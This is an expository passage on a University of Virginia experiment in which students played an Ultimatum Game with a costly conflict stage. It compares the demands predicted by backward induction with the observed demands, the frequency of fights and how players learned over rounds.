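A responder who refuses an offer in the ordinary Ultimatum Game gets nothing, whereas a country that rejects an ultimatum may win the war that follows. In an experiment at the University of Virginia, 72 students played a version with a conflict stage, in which each pair divided 10 laboratory dollars. If the responder refused the proposer's demand, each paid $2, and a random draw gave one of them the whole $10. Both knew the proposer's chance of winning, which was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group.

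Under backward induction, the responder now has a threat to fight that is worth carrying out. If the proposer has a 60% chance of winning, the fight is worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = $2 to the responder, so the proposer should offer $3 and demand $7. The predicted demands for the four groups are $3, $5, $7 and $9.

At first, demands were closer to an equal split than the theory predicts. Proposers with a 20% chance of winning asked for $4.67 on average, and responders refused every demand above $3. After several rounds in both roles, the students learned to make demands close to the predictions, though they might have split the money equally in an ordinary game. Experienced proposers with an 80% chance of winning asked for $8.67 on average when they played against newcomers.

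The students didn't learn to avoid fights. About a third of all demands led to one, although the theory predicts none. Some students also judged others more strictly than themselves. Of the 24 who began as proposers, nine later tended to refuse demands no higher than those they had made. That number fell to three in the second half of the experiment.

A conflict stage therefore seems to make refusal common even among experienced players, but it also makes each refusal less wasteful. A fight cost the pair $4 out of $10, so fighting a third of the time lost them about $1.33 per game. If a fight instead cost each player $10, even a responder with an 80% chance of winning would lose $2 on average by fighting, and backward induction would again predict that it accepts any offer. A responder who refused anyway, to defend a standard of fairness, would risk much more than these students did.
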